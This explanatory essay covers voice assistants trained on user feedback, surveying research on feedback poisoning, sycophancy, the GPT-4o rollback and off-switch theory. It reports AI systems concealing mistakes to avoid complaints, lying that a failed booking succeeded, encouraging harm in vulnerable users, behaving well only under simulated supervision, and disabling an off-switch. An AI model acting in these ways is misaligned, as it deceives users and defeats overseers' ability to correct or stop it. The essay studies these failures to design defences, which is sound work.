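*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model was trained on votes from the public, one person with ordinary user access could shift its behaviour for everyone, including what it stated as fact and how secure its code was. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check could have missed the problem. The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the total, perhaps because honest votes about other subjects do not contradict them. A company therefore cannot safely assume that the votes of thousands of honest users will cancel out those of one dishonest user.

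Hillel and colleagues used small open models and typed votes, and they did not test any defences. False facts took hold much less readily in open-ended answers than in multiple-choice ones. Commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot study.

Spoken reactions are harder to fake in large numbers than button votes. Each one takes several seconds and usually needs a device and an account, although synthetic voices remove some of the effort. However, the speaker's identity is less certain, because a spoken "no" may come from a guest, a child or an actor on television, while a button vote comes from a known account. A broadcast that set off the same "stop" in thousands of homes would look like thousands of independent complaints, even if nobody meant any harm.

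### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on lessons per user | One person's influence | Ignores some feedback from people with many failures |
| Agreement across users | Isolated false corrections | Leaves rare requests unfixed, and fails if the users are not independent |
| Speaker checks | Guests, children and television | Requires voice data, and works poorly on a word as short as "stop" |
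| Delayed updates | Sudden changes that nobody has checked | Real mistakes last longer |
| Keeping personal corrections personal | Harm to other people | Other users do not benefit from a good correction |

If 20 people each correct a rare song title once and one person sends 100 false corrections, 83% of the corrections are false (100 of 120). Counting only one correction per person reduces that to about 5% (1 of 21). But a per-person limit also reduces the influence of the people an assistant serves worst. With a limit of 10 corrections each, a user with 30 failed requests has no more influence than a user with 10.

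A rule that ten different people must agree would block the false correction. It would also stop the company from ever fixing a name that only six people ask for. People with unusual names in their contacts, who already have more trouble with speech recognition, would lose the most.

Keeping corrections personal by default seems the best starting point. A false correction then affects only the account where somebody made it. The loss from not sharing corrections is modest, because about half of the typed feedback in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study did not apply to other users. The company could share a correction more widely only after many unconnected accounts had made it and someone had checked the result. A shared smart speaker would still need to identify who was talking, since a guest's joke could otherwise be saved as the owner's preference.

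### Fewer complaints without fewer mistakes

The earlier formula for the interruption rate, *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), shows why an assistant could learn to hide its mistakes. In this example, the share of good answers that users interrupt (*f*) stays at 5%.

| Change to the assistant | Bad answers *p* | Bad answers interrupted *s* | Interruption rate *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 14% |
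| It makes half as many mistakes | 10% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Users object to half as many of its mistakes | 20% | 25% | 9% |

If training penalises every interruption equally, concealing half of the mistakes earns slightly more reward than avoiding half of them. Concealment may also be easier to learn. Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour more likely if fewer interruptions follow it, so the assistant can learn to conceal mistakes without planning to deceive anyone.

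| Behaviour | In the "Fearless" session | Why complaints might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | "Great choice!", before the wrong song | The user feels less inclined to object |
| Hiding uncertainty | No mention that two songs have this title | The user does not know there was a choice |
| Excessive brevity | "Playing it now" | The user has nothing to object to until the music starts |
| Being hard to interrupt | The announcement continues over the user's "no" | The user gives up |

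The last behaviour is especially risky if the assistant's own interruption detector supplies the reward, because an assistant that failed to detect an interruption would also avoid the penalty.

### What chatbots learned from users' reactions

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals from typed conversations with BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. They trained a classifier to predict each signal from the conversation so far. The chatbot then wrote 20 possible replies, and the classifier picked the highest-scoring one. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour. The second column is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

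| What the classifier predicted | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| The user replies with 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| The reply is not negative and has five or more words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| The reply is joyful and has five or more words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

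Choosing replies that kept people talking made the chatbot more controversial and less friendly, without making its replies better. Pang and colleagues suggest that it provoked users into answering again. Of the four signals, this is the closest to a penalty for abandonment, which would also reward an assistant for keeping the user in the conversation. Choosing replies for joy halved the number of controversial ones, but the researchers note that avoiding controversy could also keep a chatbot from discussing serious subjects.

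The best evidence from real users comes from Meta's assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji, as users did for about 0.1% of messages. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
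|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. When hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In a voice assistant, that could remove the user's chance to say "no, the other one". The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little effect.

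#### Hiding a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language model trained on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

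The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking model stopped lying about success but learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers also tried adding ordinary safety training in one task, a simulated therapy chat, but it did not help much, even when it made up 75% of the data.

In the therapy chat, the researchers also made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change. An average complaint rate would probably not reveal this either, because the vulnerable users were pleased and the other 98% had nothing to complain about.

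Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to give ratings that a model could exploit, so the study does not show how common such users are. A voice assistant has similar opportunities to exploit feedback, though, because its users often cannot see whether a task succeeded, and its memory may show which of them rarely object.

#### OpenAI's rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The updated model also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's doubts and anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

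According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the votes may not have been the main cause. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

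OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that judges an assistant by users' immediate reactions is a weak check on training that rewards those same reactions.

### Where flattery comes from

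Leaving user reactions out of training would not by itself eliminate an assistant's flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy came from earlier stages, in which models learn from ordinary text and example answers.

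This does not rule out live feedback as a cause of sycophancy, because the study covered published training recipes, not a product that keeps learning from its own users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how biased human judgements can make sycophancy worse. It proposes constraining training so that the final model stays as close as possible to the one that normal preference training would produce, without becoming more sycophantic than the starting model.

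Some of the disagreement may be due to measurement. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count doesn't separate how strongly the objection influences the model from how firm the model's answer was to begin with. Later training mostly affects the firmness of the answer.

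A model can also become too stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if the model also stops responding to good evidence. A voice assistant that resists flattery by ignoring corrections like "no, the other Alex" is still unreliable. Tests therefore need to include both correct and mistaken objections.

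### Agents that learn to avoid their off-switch

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

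Suppose the robot can also disable its off-switch, at a cost of 0.1. This table ignores the time it spends walking.

| Choice | Value if the robot takes interruptions into account | Value if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes indoors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go outside | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Disable the switch and go outside | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A robot that takes interruptions into account does best by disabling the switch. One that ignores them has no reason to.

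#### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong's solution has two parts. First, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's action with another one, such as standing still, so that the learning program treats it as the robot's own choice and not as a feature of the world. Second, the program must learn in a way that is not affected by the replaced action. Q-learning, a standard method, does this already. After taking action *a* in situation *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in situation *s*′, it updates its estimate of future reward:

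*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The maximum is over every action *a*′ available next, so Q-learning judges going outside by the best action the robot could take there, even if someone then stops it. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Forced stops therefore lower its estimate of the value of going outside, and the robot can learn to avoid them. Sarsa becomes safe if the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

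The proof relies on strong assumptions: there are a finite number of situations, the robot can reach all of them, and it keeps trying every action in each. To allow this exploration, the off-switch cannot always work at first. Under one valid schedule, the switch takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√*n* on the *n*-th visit to a situation, which is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. Few people would accept a voice assistant that ignored one "stop" in ten while it learned. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that interrupting individual agents can change what a central server learns for all of them, which matters for a company that trains one assistant on millions of homes.

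Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four methods on a small off-switch puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of safety tests. In this puzzle, the goal is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption. Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa disabled it, and so did an evolutionary method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward.

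In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped it if it cheated in the simulation. The evolutionary method produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to cheat in both and got caught, so it earned less reward, but the supervisor learned that something was wrong.

Agents that ignore interruptions can also ignore harmful changes to their own actions. In a third test, the agents that left the off-switch alone also drank whisky, without accounting for how it would make their later moves random.

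These results give little reassurance about current speech models. Many of the methods described earlier score whole replies or conversations and make the best ones more likely. This is closer to the evolutionary search than to Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe.

#### What a penalty for stops would change

Safe interruptibility also assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward and that interruptions are not part of it. A penalty for each "stop" breaks the second assumption. Suppose the robot's designers subtract 1 from the reward for the action before every interruption. Going outside then loses 0.5 on average, so even Q-learning values it at 0.5. Disabling the switch is still worth 0.9, so Q-learning, which was safe without the penalty, now has a reason to disable it.

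*Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learns from a person's choices between clips of its behaviour. The agent gains nothing by avoiding interruption, because the person would never choose a clip in which it did so. This protection works only if the person can recognise the avoidance. It is obvious when a robot disables a switch, but an assistant that avoids interruption by saying "playing it now" looks normal.

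### A stop as evidence of what the user wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, approach the problem differently. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If *U* is the action's value to the person, and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, the advantage of waiting is

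Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. A person who never makes mistakes allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so Δ is never below zero. The robot has no reason to disable its switch, because a stop tells it that the action was wrong.

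The argument weakens when the person makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off-switch would be a bad idea. The argument also fails when the robot is overconfident. Suppose a correct payment is worth 1 and a wrong one −20, and the user gives the wrong response 5% of the time, whether the payment is correct or wrong.

| Assistant's confidence in the payment | Value of paying at once | Value of waiting | Chance the payment is wrong after a "stop" |
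|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.58 | 0.91 | 28% |
| 99.9% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.9% |

If the assistant is 98% confident that a payment is correct, it should wait before paying and cancel if the user says "stop", because the "stop" raises the chance of a mistake far above the 5% at which cancelling makes sense. If it is 99.9% confident, it would calculate that it should pay without waiting and ignore a "stop". When the true probability is 98%, this overconfidence lowers the average result from 0.91 to 0.58.

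With speech, the 5% would also have to include microphone and recogniser errors. An assistant that often mistakes the television for its user has less reason to defer to anything it hears. Making the assistant less confident would only partly help, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it less useful. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, but a robot with the wrong beliefs would still reach the wrong answer.

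### Should "stop" count against the assistant?

The two theories fit different cases, although they seem to conflict. Under one, the agent should learn nothing from a stop, and under the other, it should treat the stop as evidence. The person who brings the robot in from the rain is not criticising its work, while the user who stops a payment probably is. A voice assistant often cannot tell which case it is in, because people also say "stop" when the phone rings.

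Companies should therefore leave bare stop commands out of the reward. A stop gives little information about what would have been better, and penalising the assistant for being stopped gives it a reason to become harder to stop. Leaving stops out may do little harm. Alexa's early rewriting system deleted every "stop" in the middle of a session and still reduced defects by over 30%, because it learned from the requests that came next.

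A company can leave stops out of the reward and still keep the sessions that contain them in the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted sessions can also bias what an agent learns. The company can use stops to choose sessions to check, along with a random sample of uninterrupted sessions, and then train on what the checks find. If the user said "no, the Taylor Swift one", the company can use the correction as the right answer without separately penalizing the assistant for needing it.

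Whether the assistant stops when told to should not depend on this training. Even without a penalty for stops, an assistant rewarded for finishing tasks loses that reward when someone stops it, as the warehouse robot did in the rain. A separate program can silence the assistant and hold any pending action, and engineers can test that program on every new version of the assistant.
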